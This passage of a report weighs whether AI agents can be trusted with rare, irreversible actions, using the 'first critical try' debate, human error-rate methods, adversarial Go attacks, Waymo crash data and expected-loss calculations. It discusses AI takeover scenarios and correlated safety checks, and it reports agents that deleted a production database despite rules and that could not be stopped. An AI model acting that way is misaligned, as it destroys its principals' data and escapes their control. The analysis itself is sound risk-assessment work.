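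One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that the dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker AI will carry over to stronger AI, and that the post gives no way to estimate it. Another suggests that Yudkowsky expects a single important difference between weaker and stronger AI to be fatal, while optimists expect fewer such differences or think it would take more than one. Sam Marks, who had criticised Yudkowsky's framing in 2022, writes that work on weaker systems can substantially change the chance of a catastrophe. The size of that change depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

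Historical examples support both sides, so they don't settle the matter. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) cites the moon landing as a complex undertaking that worked the first time, after engineers had learned enough in similar but less dangerous settings. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1, also succeeded.

Cubesats, small satellites that universities often build, are less encouraging. According to a former aerospace engineer in the thread, about half of those launched up to 2009 never made contact or were lost within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 per cent. The engineer attributes this mostly to companies that launched many identical satellites and to new builders who bought parts that had already flown, so that even their first satellites drew on earlier attempts.

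Going step by step works only if the early steps reveal something about the later ones. A commenter gives the example of a nuclear bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe. Physicists could address that fear with calculations because they had a good theory of the reactions involved. Researchers have no comparable theory of what a far more capable AI would do, so they rely more on experiments and hope the results carry over.

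### Whether a first critical try has to come

Any action can be a critical try if it relies on an assumption that would be disastrous if false. Carlsmith points out that this includes drinking from a new bottle of water. Someone who drinks poison can't learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because the water is so unlikely to be poisoned. To show that a try is worrying, one therefore needs reason to think that failure is both reasonably likely and final.

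A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asks what "one-shot" adds to "extinction risk", since extinction is always irreversible. Another commenter answers that a critical try is an action that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. People might have time to try several ways of deflecting an asteroid before it hit Earth, but launching a hostile superintelligence could end all attempts at once.

Carlsmith asks whether such a moment has to come at all. He ties it to a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Once AI has this ability, people's safety depends on what it chooses to do, and no longer on what it is unable to do. He distinguishes four forms of the advantage:

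| Form | What would lead to disaster | Prospects of avoiding it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over, without help from others | Possible if the rest of the world stays powerful enough relative to each AI system |
| Coordinated | Several agents try to take over together | Harder, because people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at around the same time, without coordinating | Harder still, because keeping agents from coordinating is not enough |
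| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term form, because people have more time to notice and respond |

If no single agent can ever take over alone, the first critical try in its most familiar form never happens. Carlsmith thinks this is worth working towards. But if AI development continues without slowing down, he thinks some group of agents will probably be able to take over together eventually.

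Yudkowsky replies that a plan to have several superintelligences restrain one another must itself work the first time, because if it fails, everyone dies and nobody can try a different plan. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such a plan removes the need to get things right the first time. But it does not show how likely the plan is to fail, and Carlsmith hopes to reduce that probability.

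There may also be no clear moment to prepare for. Carlsmith notes that successive AI systems might each have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last, and that people might not know when one could succeed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, argues in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that being "first" is a matter of degree. The first rocket flight to orbit was very much a first try, but a crewed flight to the space station is hardly one if ten identical capsules have already made the trip safely. Developers can therefore make a critical try less of a first by testing AI in very similar situations that it doesn't recognise as tests. They can also make the try less critical by adding monitoring and backup protections.

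Kokotajlo still expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. He guesses that people would get through a single try about two times in three if the usual optimism were their only problem. If two such tries were independent, the chance of getting through both would be about 44 per cent. He thinks that commercial competition and a poor understanding of AI make the real odds considerably worse. These are personal estimates, and the 44 per cent figure depends on his guess about a single try.

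### When others can learn from the first failure

If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. But most decisive actions by AI agents are final only for the people who depend on them, so others can learn from the failures. PocketOS could not recover the weekend it lost to an agent's deletion, but Railway later added a delay to deletions, which protects other customers from copies of the same agent.

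How much others can learn from early failures depends on timing. Suppose 10,000 companies each plan to have an agent perform the same irreversible migration, and a hidden fault makes it fail every time. If they spread the migrations evenly over a year, about 27 happen each day, and if the vendor needs ten days to find and repair the fault, about 270 companies lose their data. If they all migrate on the same night, all 10,000 lose it. Many separate decisive actions can therefore amount to a single attempt if copies of an agent share a fault and all act before anyone can respond.

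For each company, the premise that there is no retry holds by definition. The premise that correction can fail also applies almost unchanged. PocketOS kept its backups in the volume that the agent deleted, and Yue could not stop her agent from her phone. Viking 1 shows that a system can come to depend on a single means of repair as its spares fail. For example, a company might have two administrator accounts, one of which stopped working months ago. If an agent removes the working account's permissions by mistake, nobody may be able to restore them.

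The premise about novelty applies least well to AI agents. A company can rehearse a deletion in a copy of its system with the same volumes, permissions and access tokens, so the rehearsal can include nearly everything that makes the real deletion dangerous. The copy may still lack a detail that nobody knew mattered, but a successful rehearsal is some evidence about the real deletion. Firing a new spacecraft's landing engine is harder to rehearse, because engineers can run the engine many times on the ground but can't rehearse firing it after 11 months in space.

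## How learned systems and people differ on rare decisive actions

People cannot rehearse rare decisive actions perfectly either. A reactor operator may work for 30 years without a serious emergency, and many airline pilots retire without ever having an engine fail in flight. Engineers have long estimated how often such people would fail, and these estimates are a useful standard for an AI agent that takes over a similar job.

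### Error rates for people

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will get a task wrong. One of its oldest methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in their draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst splits a task into small steps, looks up an error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress or poor training. In an example from THERP's tables, given in the Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011), an operator choosing from a panel of similar controls distinguished only by labels picks the wrong one 3 times in 1,000. That rate can be as low as 1 in 1,000 in good conditions and as high as 9 in 1,000 in bad ones.

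The analyst then combines the steps and allows for errors that share a cause. Suppose a colleague checks the operator's choice and has a 1 in 20 chance of missing a mistake. If the check is independent, a wrong choice gets through 1.5 times in 10,000. If the colleague tends to trust the operator, an analyst might class their errors as highly dependent. THERP's formula raises the chance of missing the mistake to just over a half, and a wrong choice gets through 16 times in 10,000.

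A quicker method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. The analyst first chooses one of nine general kinds of task. Five of them show the range:

| Kind of task | Error probability in good conditions |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% |
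| Changing the state of a system in a single attempt, without supervision or procedures | 26% |
| Complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Familiar, well-designed and highly practised task, done several times an hour | 0.04% |

The analyst then multiplies this figure by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. The factor is (E − 1) × A + 1, where E is the condition's largest multiplier and A is the share of its full effect that applies. In an example from *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), the error probability starts at 0.3 per cent. The operator is rather inexperienced (a factor of 1.8), has to use a technique opposite to the usual one (6) and underestimates the risk (3.4). The error probability is then 0.3 × 1.8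 × 6 × 3.4, or about 11 per cent.

HEART's largest multiplier is for unfamiliarity with the task. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) puts it at about 17, compared with 11 for time pressure and 2 for severe emotional stress. A person who follows procedures but does not know the task would therefore fail about 5 per cent of the time instead of 0.3 per cent. Maximum time pressure would raise this to 56 per cent, almost the same as in the top row of the table. By these estimates, rarity is one of the conditions that most increase human error, because people seldom become familiar with tasks they rarely perform.

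#### How far to trust the figures

In the best-known test of these methods, Barry Kirwan and colleagues had 30 practitioners estimate the error probabilities of 30 tasks without seeing the true values, which the researchers knew. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten HEART and ten a third method. According to Bell and Holroyd, the estimates from all three methods correlated with the true values and were reasonably accurate, but practitioners did not apply the methods consistently enough.

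Bell and Holroyd also warn that two people can get very different results from HEART on the same task. An analyst can easily count the same problem twice, for instance by choosing the "totally unfamiliar" kind of task and then multiplying by 17 for unfamiliarity. When NASA compared methods for its own missions, it found THERP much stronger on physical actions than on thinking and deciding. French and colleagues (2009) object in *Human Reliability Analysis* that no method brings together what researchers know about individuals, teams and organisations. In *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) called for testing the methods against how real crews perform in simulators, and an international project to do this was then under way in Norway.

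The data are also sparse. Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers and other sources to check HEART's multipliers, and only 180 papers met their standard. They raised the multiplier for stress from 1.3 to 2 based on a few studies, and suspect it should be higher still.

Researchers can check an estimated human error rate only for tasks common enough that they can count the errors. The estimate for a decisive action that an operator takes once in a career is therefore extrapolated from more ordinary work, as it would be for an AI agent.

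### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect with letters, road hazards, images of baggage and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security staff show it too.

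*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people wanted before reporting one changed by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The paper found no reliable change in their ability to tell a target from its surroundings.

An invented example shows why people might do this. A screener who checks 10,000 bags, of which 100 contain a weapon, misses 7 per cent of the weapons and wrongly stops 7 per cent of the harmless bags. That makes seven misses and 693 false alarms. Suppose the screener becomes more reluctant to stop a bag and so misses 30 weapons. Under a standard model of such decisions, false alarms fall to about 75, and total errors fall from 700 to about 105. The change is sensible if all errors are equally bad, but terrible if a missed weapon can bring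 down an aircraft.

The shift toward not reporting targets was larger in studies that told people after every image whether they were right than in studies that gave no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that being told many times in a row that "nothing there" was correct teaches people not to expect a target. Many real screeners get little immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem.

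The studies have other weaknesses. Small ones tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that researchers left dull results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because researchers had not reported enough data for the rest. Most studies also put targets in 2 to 5 per cent of images, whereas the rate in cancer screening and baggage checks is well below 1 per cent.

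The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Someone who approves an agent's commands all day, almost all of them harmless, is in much the same position as these searchers.

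### Rehearsing an emergency that may never come

Airlines prepare for rare emergencies by making them common in training. Pilots typically return to a simulator about every six months to practice handling engine failures, fires, sudden changes of wind and losses of cabin pressure. A pilot may have handled dozens of engine failures in the simulator without ever having one in flight.

The standard exercise is an engine failure during take-off. Before every take-off, the crew works out a decision speed, above which the aircraft can no longer stop safely on the runway. If an engine fails below that speed, the pilot brakes; above it, the pilot keeps the aircraft straight, takes off and climbs on the remaining power. The crew has settled the hardest question, whether to stop or take off, before the emergency begins. Once the aircraft is climbing safely, the pilots take more time and work through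 a checklist. One pilot confirms that they have identified the correct engine before the other shuts it down.

Shutting down the wrong engine can decide the outcome of a flight. In January 1989, the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the working engine instead of the damaged one, and 47 people died when the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England.

Pilots in a simulator expect something to fail, so they practise responding to a failure more than being surprised by one. Instructors also cannot anticipate every emergency. When birds disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus over New York in January 2009, the crew's checklist was written for a failure at cruising height, and they had time for only part of it. They landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived. Their skill carried over to an emergency they had not rehearsed in that form, but one success is weak evidence of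 how other crews would do.

### Six proposed differences

An AI agent can rehearse rare actions far more often than a pilot can, which might make it better at them. Researchers and engineers have suggested several differences between learned systems and people in performing such actions, some favouring the machine and some the person. The evidence for these differences varies greatly.

| Proposed difference | Evidence |
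|---|---|
| A learned system can be better than any person on average and still fail where a novice would not | Researchers have measured this in Go; for agents it is an argument |
| One trigger can make every copy fail | It has happened in single incidents, but its frequency is unknown |
| A deployed model does not learn from a near miss | This follows from how most systems work, but its effect on failure rates is only an argument |
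| It may not slow down when the stakes rise | This is only an argument |
| It does not tire | Researchers have measured fatigue in people; whether agents get worse during long jobs is unsettled |
| Testers can rerun it from the same state | This follows from how the systems work, and testers do it routinely |

#### Superhuman play with a blind spot

The best evidence on blind spots comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The program KataGo plays it far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then to surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The second program is still weak enough at Go for an amateur to beat.

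More computation did not remove the weakness, since the attacking program could still win when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, then learned the attacker's strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the fault was not limited to one network.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers then trained their attacker further, and it won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. After KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, the researchers trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply.

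These win rates are lower than against the undefended program, so the extra training helped. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen, but the weakness was not fully fixed, even though the researchers judge that all the positions are easy for a person to play correctly. KataGo may have improved since 2024.

The implications for an agent that deletes databases are less clear. The researchers found the weakness with a program that played a huge number of games in search of one, and an ordinary opponent would hardly ever find it by chance. The result is most worrying for actions that someone would profit from corrupting, such as large payments. When nobody is trying to cause a failure, a similar weakness might stay hidden for years, or an unusual combination of circumstances might expose it.

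People also have blind spots that machines lack. A person who misses 30 per cent of rare targets in a search would have found most of the missed ones if such targets had been common. People make careless mistakes with databases too. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair a backup database late in the evening and deleted the data on the main server by mistake. Like the agent at PocketOS, he had acted on the wrong copy. Several backup methods turned out not to work, and the company permanently lost about six hours of data.

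#### Copies that fail together

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail may make them all fail. Suppose 10,000 sites each meet the same unusual situation once a year. If each site has a human operator with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, about 100 sites will fail each year, and the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If all the sites use copies of one agent, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the situation triggers a fault in every copy, the average is also 100 failures a year, but on average no site fails in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 fail in the remaining year.

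The risk to a single site is the same in both cases, but an insurer or a government might cope with 100 failures every year and not with 10,000 at once. A clean record is also weaker evidence that the copies are safe, because one would expect several years without a failure before they all failed together.

A small example occurred in Phoenix in December 2023, when a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards at an odd angle. A driverless Waymo car misjudged how the pickup would move and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Two human drivers could have made the same mistake, but the first driver's error would have been weak evidence that the second would make it too. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo corrected the software across its fleet within weeks.

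That repair shows the advantage of identical copies, which can all be changed at once, whereas an airline cannot give all its pilots a new reflex overnight. Copies also do not always fail together, because their inputs differ slightly and software picks their words partly at random. If the deletion command has a 30 per cent chance of appearing in a given situation, about 30 per cent of the copies in that situation will issue it.

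People's errors are also correlated. Pilots learn from the same manuals, and a mistake in a procedure can mislead everyone who follows it. People and AI agents therefore differ only in how correlated their errors are, and nobody has measured how large that difference is. Using models from several companies should reduce the risk but may not eliminate it, since one human player beat several different Go programs with the same trick.

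#### Learning from a near miss

An engineer who almost deletes the wrong database will probably double-check for years. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so an agent with a 1 in 100 chance of making that mistake before a near miss still has a 1 in 100 chance afterwards. Similarly, the first Waymo car's collision did not make the second car any better at avoiding one.

Developers can partly make up for this. A harness can save notes from one session and load them into the next, although Summer Yue's experience shows that an instruction can be lost when the harness shortens a conversation. A vendor can also train the next version on a near miss, which passes the lesson on to every customer. But someone has to notice and report the near miss first, and an agent that nearly deletes a database may leave no sign that anything was wrong.

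People sometimes learn the wrong lesson, however. The searchers who got feedback after every image learned that targets were rare and became less likely to report one. An operator who skips a check 100 times without harm may conclude that the check is pointless. A fixed model does not drift like this between sessions, so its test results stay valid while it meets the same kinds of situation. It could still drift within a long session, where a hundred uneventful deletions in the transcript might make another more likely. It is unclear whether these effects favor agents or people overall.

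#### Slowing down when the stakes rise

People often take more care when more depends on the result. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones more quickly and accurately. When reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger influence.

High stakes can also make people perform worse, because they often come with fear and haste. A pilot with a burning engine, for example, has good reason to be careful but little time to act. The HEART method doubles its estimated error rate for severe stress and multiplies it by up to 11 for time pressure.

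An agent does not feel fear before a risky action, but it may not take more care either. The model uses the same amount of computation for each token of a command, whether the command lists some files or deletes a database. A model that reasons in writing can write more before a step that looks difficult, but an irreversible deletion may look easy. Developers can tell the agent to check before every deletion, but rules against destructive commands did not stop PocketOS's agent.

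To slow down at the right moment, an agent must also recognise it. The agents in the Princeton study were often poor at telling their successes from their failures, and the one at PocketOS wrote that it had mistaken live data for a test copy. People make this kind of mistake too, which is why HEART includes a multiplier of up to 4 for misjudging the risk. It is plausible that agents take less care than people when it matters, but testing this would require an experiment in which both do the same task at low and high stakes.

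#### Running the same moment again

When a crew shuts down the wrong engine, investigators have a single event to study. They can put other crews through the same failure in a simulator, but those are different people, and a crew that has seen the failure once will be ready for it the next time.

With an agent, testers can restore the transcript and files from just before the mistake and run it from there 1,000 times, while blocking the actual deletion. If the agent issues the deletion command in 900 runs, the mistake was very likely from that point. If it does so in three, the company was unlucky. The testers can then change one thing, such as the wording of a rule, and run it another 1,000 times to see whether the rate falls.

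Testers can measure an agent's failure probability at one exact moment, which is probably the clearest advantage of a learned system. Human reliability analysis gives only averages over many people and workplaces, so HEART's figure of 0.3 per cent does not describe any particular operator on a given morning.

They need the same version of the model, though, which the vendor may have withdrawn. They also have to restore everything outside the model that could affect the result. The result holds only for the saved state, and the agent is very unlikely to encounter exactly that state again.

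#### Work without fatigue

People make more errors when they are tired, bored or distracted. Bell and Williams report that errors are about 2.4 times as likely at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon, and that each 24 hours without sleep adds about 20 per cent. By their figures, boredom multiplies errors by about 1.4 and distraction by up to 4. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, the reluctance to report targets, which Caruso and colleagues found, may explain only some of the misses.

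An agent works equally well at any hour and can examine its thousandth image as carefully as its first. This advantage over people is real but limited, because fatigue increases human error much less than unfamiliarity can. By HEART's figures, a person at three in the morning after a night without sleep is about three times as likely to make an error as the same person rested in the afternoon, while unfamiliarity alone can make an error 17 times as likely.

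Like people, agents may get worse during a long job, since it can trigger compaction, but METR's data don't settle whether they become more likely to fail as a task goes on. If they do, a user can restore them by starting a new session, which is quicker than the night's sleep a tired person needs.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Driving has the most data on learned systems and people doing the same dangerous job, and most of that data comes from Waymo. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, either carrying passengers or between trips, mainly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

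Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have changed the result considerably, but the reduction would still be roughly 85 to 99 per cent. It has also persisted as the cars drove further, with Waymo (2026) reporting 94 per cent over 220 million miles in its update to March 2026.

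The gain is at least as large for severe crashes as for mild ones. This matters for rare decisive actions because a system with a good average but a few terrible failures would have a smaller gain for severe crashes.

#### Which crashes became rarer

Waymo's improvement over human drivers differs greatly between kinds of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, and two instead of 72 in crashes that involved no other vehicle or person. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only 48 per cent, from 169 to 88. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier peer-reviewed comparison, at 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions at intersections.

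This pattern fits the idea that machines improve most on human drivers where people fail through inattention, drink or tiredness. But Waymo's cars also keep to speed limits and have sensors on all sides, which could also help explain it. Waymo's figures do not separate crashes by fault, so human drivers behind the robotaxis may have caused some of the remaining rear-end crashes.

#### Objections to the comparison

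One objection is that the human drivers include drunk and distracted people in old cars. Insurance data partly address this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the newest cars, with modern safety aids. No comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

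The conditions were also fairly easy. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travelled only on city streets that Waymo had mapped in advance. Waymo's main cities have little snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways. The cars can also ask a person at a remote centre for information in confusing situations, so the record is not of a machine working entirely alone. Waymo combines the miles from many software versions, so a good average could hide a new fault in the latest one.

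Waymo did the main analysis itself, but the company used legally required crash reports, published the data, and followed peer-reviewed methods. The choice of comparison matters more than possible dishonesty. Human drivers have 6.71 reported injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where Waymo drives, but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so an unadjusted national average would mislead.

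A robotaxi is also a poor model for an agent that runs commands. Its engineers built it for one task, it meets difficult traffic every day, and it can usually stop if something is wrong. An agent asked to tidy up files may face its first irreversible deletion in a situation that nobody planned for. Waymo's record shows that a learned system can be better than people at avoiding severe harm when it gets constant practice at the job.

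#### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result on whether its cars cause fewer deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016, but their figure applies only to a record without a death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a man in another vehicle died. The Waymo car was not to blame, but the company's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. One such death over that distance gives an upper bound of about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. The human rate is only a rough standard, because it includes motorways and country roads.

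The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the same category includes both. But deaths might not have fallen if Waymo's few serious crashes were unusually deadly, for example because the software rarely missed an obstacle but hit it at full speed when it did. Three crashes are too few to tell whether they were unusually deadly.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the fatal mistakes people make. But every crash began with a human error, so the simulation could not include a fatal mistake that only a machine would make.

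## Deciding whether to entrust a decisive action to an agent

If a company doesn't let an agent take a decisive action, a person or a conventional program usually has to take it instead. The company therefore has to compare the agent with that alternative and count what it would save by switching.

The usual measure is expected loss, the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. Let p be the upper bound on the agent's failure probability and h the failure probability of whoever would otherwise act. If a failure costs L and the agent saves s each time, the company should use the agent when

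p × L < h × L + s

Dividing by L gives p < h + s/L. The agent's failure rate can therefore be higher than the alternative's, but by less than the saving divided by the loss.

Suppose a failure costs 10 million dollars and automation saves 500 dollars each time. If the alternative never fails, the agent must fail less than once in 20,000 occasions. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 60,000 trials without a failure. If the alternative is a person who fails once in 1,000 occasions, the limit rises to 1.05 failures in 1,000, and about 2,900 trials without a failure are enough.

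In the second case, the saving hardly affects the number of trials needed. Doubling it to 1,000 dollars would reduce that number by only about 130, but the company would need about 20,000 trials if the person failed once in 10,000 occasions instead of once in 1,000. The person's error rate is often the least certain number in the calculation, because analysts extrapolate it from more ordinary work. A manager who wants to use the agent can also justify it by assuming a high human error rate, so it is safer to use a figure near the low end of the plausible range.

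Strictly, expected loss depends on the agent's average failure probability given the evidence, which is lower than the upper bound. Under Laplace's rule of succession, about 950 clean trials would bring that average below 1.05 in 1,000. Using the upper bound triples the number of trials but protects the company if Laplace's prior is too optimistic. The drawback is that, if the agent really is better, the person goes on making mistakes while the tests continue.

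Testing can also cost more than it saves. If each trial costs five dollars, 60,000 trials cost 300,000 dollars. At 500 dollars per occasion, the company needs 600 occasions to earn that back, or 50 years at one occasion a month. A vendor could spread the cost over many customers, but only if its trials resemble each customer's case.

### When the loss would be ruinous

A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10 million dollars has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 10,000 dollars. Treating the two as equal is reasonable for a large firm that makes thousands of such decisions and can cover its failures with the money it saves by using agents. For a firm worth 10 million dollars, a single failure would wipe it out before later savings could make up the loss.

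In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring gains and losses by the logarithm of a person's wealth, so that a given loss counts for more when it is a larger share of that wealth. Suppose the company in the example has 12 million dollars and the alternative never fails. On Bernoulli's measure, the agent must fail less than once in 43,000 occasions instead of once in 20,000. With 10.1 million dollars, the limit is about once in 93,000. If a failure would take all the company's money, the loss is infinite on this scale, and no saving justifies any extra risk. This rule is too strict, since every business accepts some risk of ruin in return for profit.

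The owners could instead limit the total chance of ruin. Suppose the company performs the action every month for 20 years, or 240 times. A failure probability of 1 in 20,000 gives a 1.2 per cent chance of ruin over that period, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives 21 per cent. Owners who would accept a 1 per cent chance of ruin need a failure probability no higher than about 1 in 24,000.

The risk of ruin can also be a reason to use the agent. If a person would fail once in 1,000 occasions and the agent once in 2,000, using the agent cuts the company's 20-year chance of ruin from 21 to 11 per cent.

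Insurance can turn a ruinous loss into an affordable premium, as long as the insurer could survive many copies of the agent failing together.

### Changing the action so that one mistake no longer decides

Making a mistake recoverable is often easier than proving that the agent won't make one. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway began holding volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours before erasing them. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delays deleting the backups, because the old command hid them from the customer when it deleted the volume.

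With this delay, a wrong deletion becomes a disaster only if nobody notices it for 48 hours. Suppose people overlook 2 per cent of wrong deletions for that long. The agent then has to fail less than once in 400 occasions instead of once in 20,000, and the number of clean trials needed to show this falls from 60,000 to about 1,200. Some loss remains, since a service may still be down until someone restores its data.

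Two days would have been enough time to notice the loss at PocketOS, where Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, according to the account quoted in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. But a company that lost an archive of old tax records might not notice for a year.

The delay also works only if the agent can't end it. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days, but users can empty it immediately. An agent with permission to empty the trash could make a deletion permanent, perhaps while tidying up.

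Companies also need to rehearse the recovery. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a post on Railway's support forum, an anonymous customer reported that they reattached a volume deleted by mistake but could not recover the data. The customer lost only development data, and the fault may not have been Railway's, since they asked what they had done wrong.

Another remedy is to carry out the action in stages. Suppose an agent must move 100 customers' records, and losing them all would cost 10 million dollars. If it moves one customer at a time and someone checks each result, a fault that would spoil every move costs 100,000 dollars before someone stops the work. If each move instead fails independently, with the same probability as a single big move, the expected loss doesn't change. But the company risks occasional small losses instead of one ruinous loss,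 and it learns how reliable the agent is as the work proceeds.

A company can also leave the final step to a conventional program. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends using agents to organise work and fixed scripts for critical tasks such as updating a database. A script can save an "undo file" that records the original state, but it will still act on the wrong target if the agent gives it one.

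#### Payments and other actions that resist undoing

Devvret Rishi, whose company Rubrik sells a tool for reversing agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. A hosting company can restore a deleted storage volume itself, but a company that has paid an outsider needs the recipient to return the money.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort agents' actions into 12 classes, largely by how reversible they are. Six of them show the range:

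| Action | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting for a person | Writing an email for someone to send | Full |
| Limited transaction | Blocking a card, or trading within a cancellation window | Partial |
| Outside communication | Notifying a customer | Hard to reverse |
| Moving funds | Releasing a wire transfer | None |
| Regulatory filing | Reporting suspicious activity | None, and it has legal effect |
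| Changing access or infrastructure | Altering permissions | None, and it adds to other risks |

The classes are only a rough guide. A company that keeps a copy of its old permissions can restore them, but someone may misuse the new ones first.

When nobody can undo an action, a company may still be able to delay it. For example, holding each outgoing payment for a day leaves time to cancel it. The company can also limit the amount at risk. If the agent can never lose more than 100,000 dollars, a saving of 500 dollars justifies a failure probability of up to 1 in 200. Showing that the agent is this reliable takes about 600 trials without a failure. The limit has to cover the total over a period, or the agent could exceed it with many small payments.

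Some actions are too urgent to delay, such as declining a fraudulent card payment, which a bank has only milliseconds to do. In these cases, the agent must either be reliable enough on its own or work within limits that other software enforces.

### What a second check adds

The simplest safeguard is to have another person or system confirm the action. If two independent checks each miss 1 per cent of mistakes, both will miss the same mistake once in 10,000 times. If each check misses a mistake with probability c and their misses have a correlation of r, the chance that both miss it is c² + r × c × (1 − c).

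| Correlation between the checks | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 330 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

When the misses of two checks have a correlation of 0.3, the second check misses about 31 per cent of the mistakes that get past the first. Improving both checks hardly changes that share. If each missed only 1 mistake in 1,000, both would still miss about 1 in 3,300, compared with 1 in a million if their misses were independent.

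A mediocre second check that is independent of the first can be more useful than a better one whose failures are correlated with the first's. If the first check misses 1 per cent of mistakes and an independent second check misses 5 per cent, both miss about one mistake in 2,000. That is about a sixth as often as two checks that each miss 1 per cent and whose failures have a correlation of 0.3.

Checks are more likely to fail together when they rely on the same information. If an agent writes that a volume belongs to staging and a second model reads this when deciding whether to approve the deletion, the second model may accept the claim. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that one agent's output can become a premise for others. A short program that looks up the volume in the hosting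 company's records would not repeat the mistake unless the records were also wrong.

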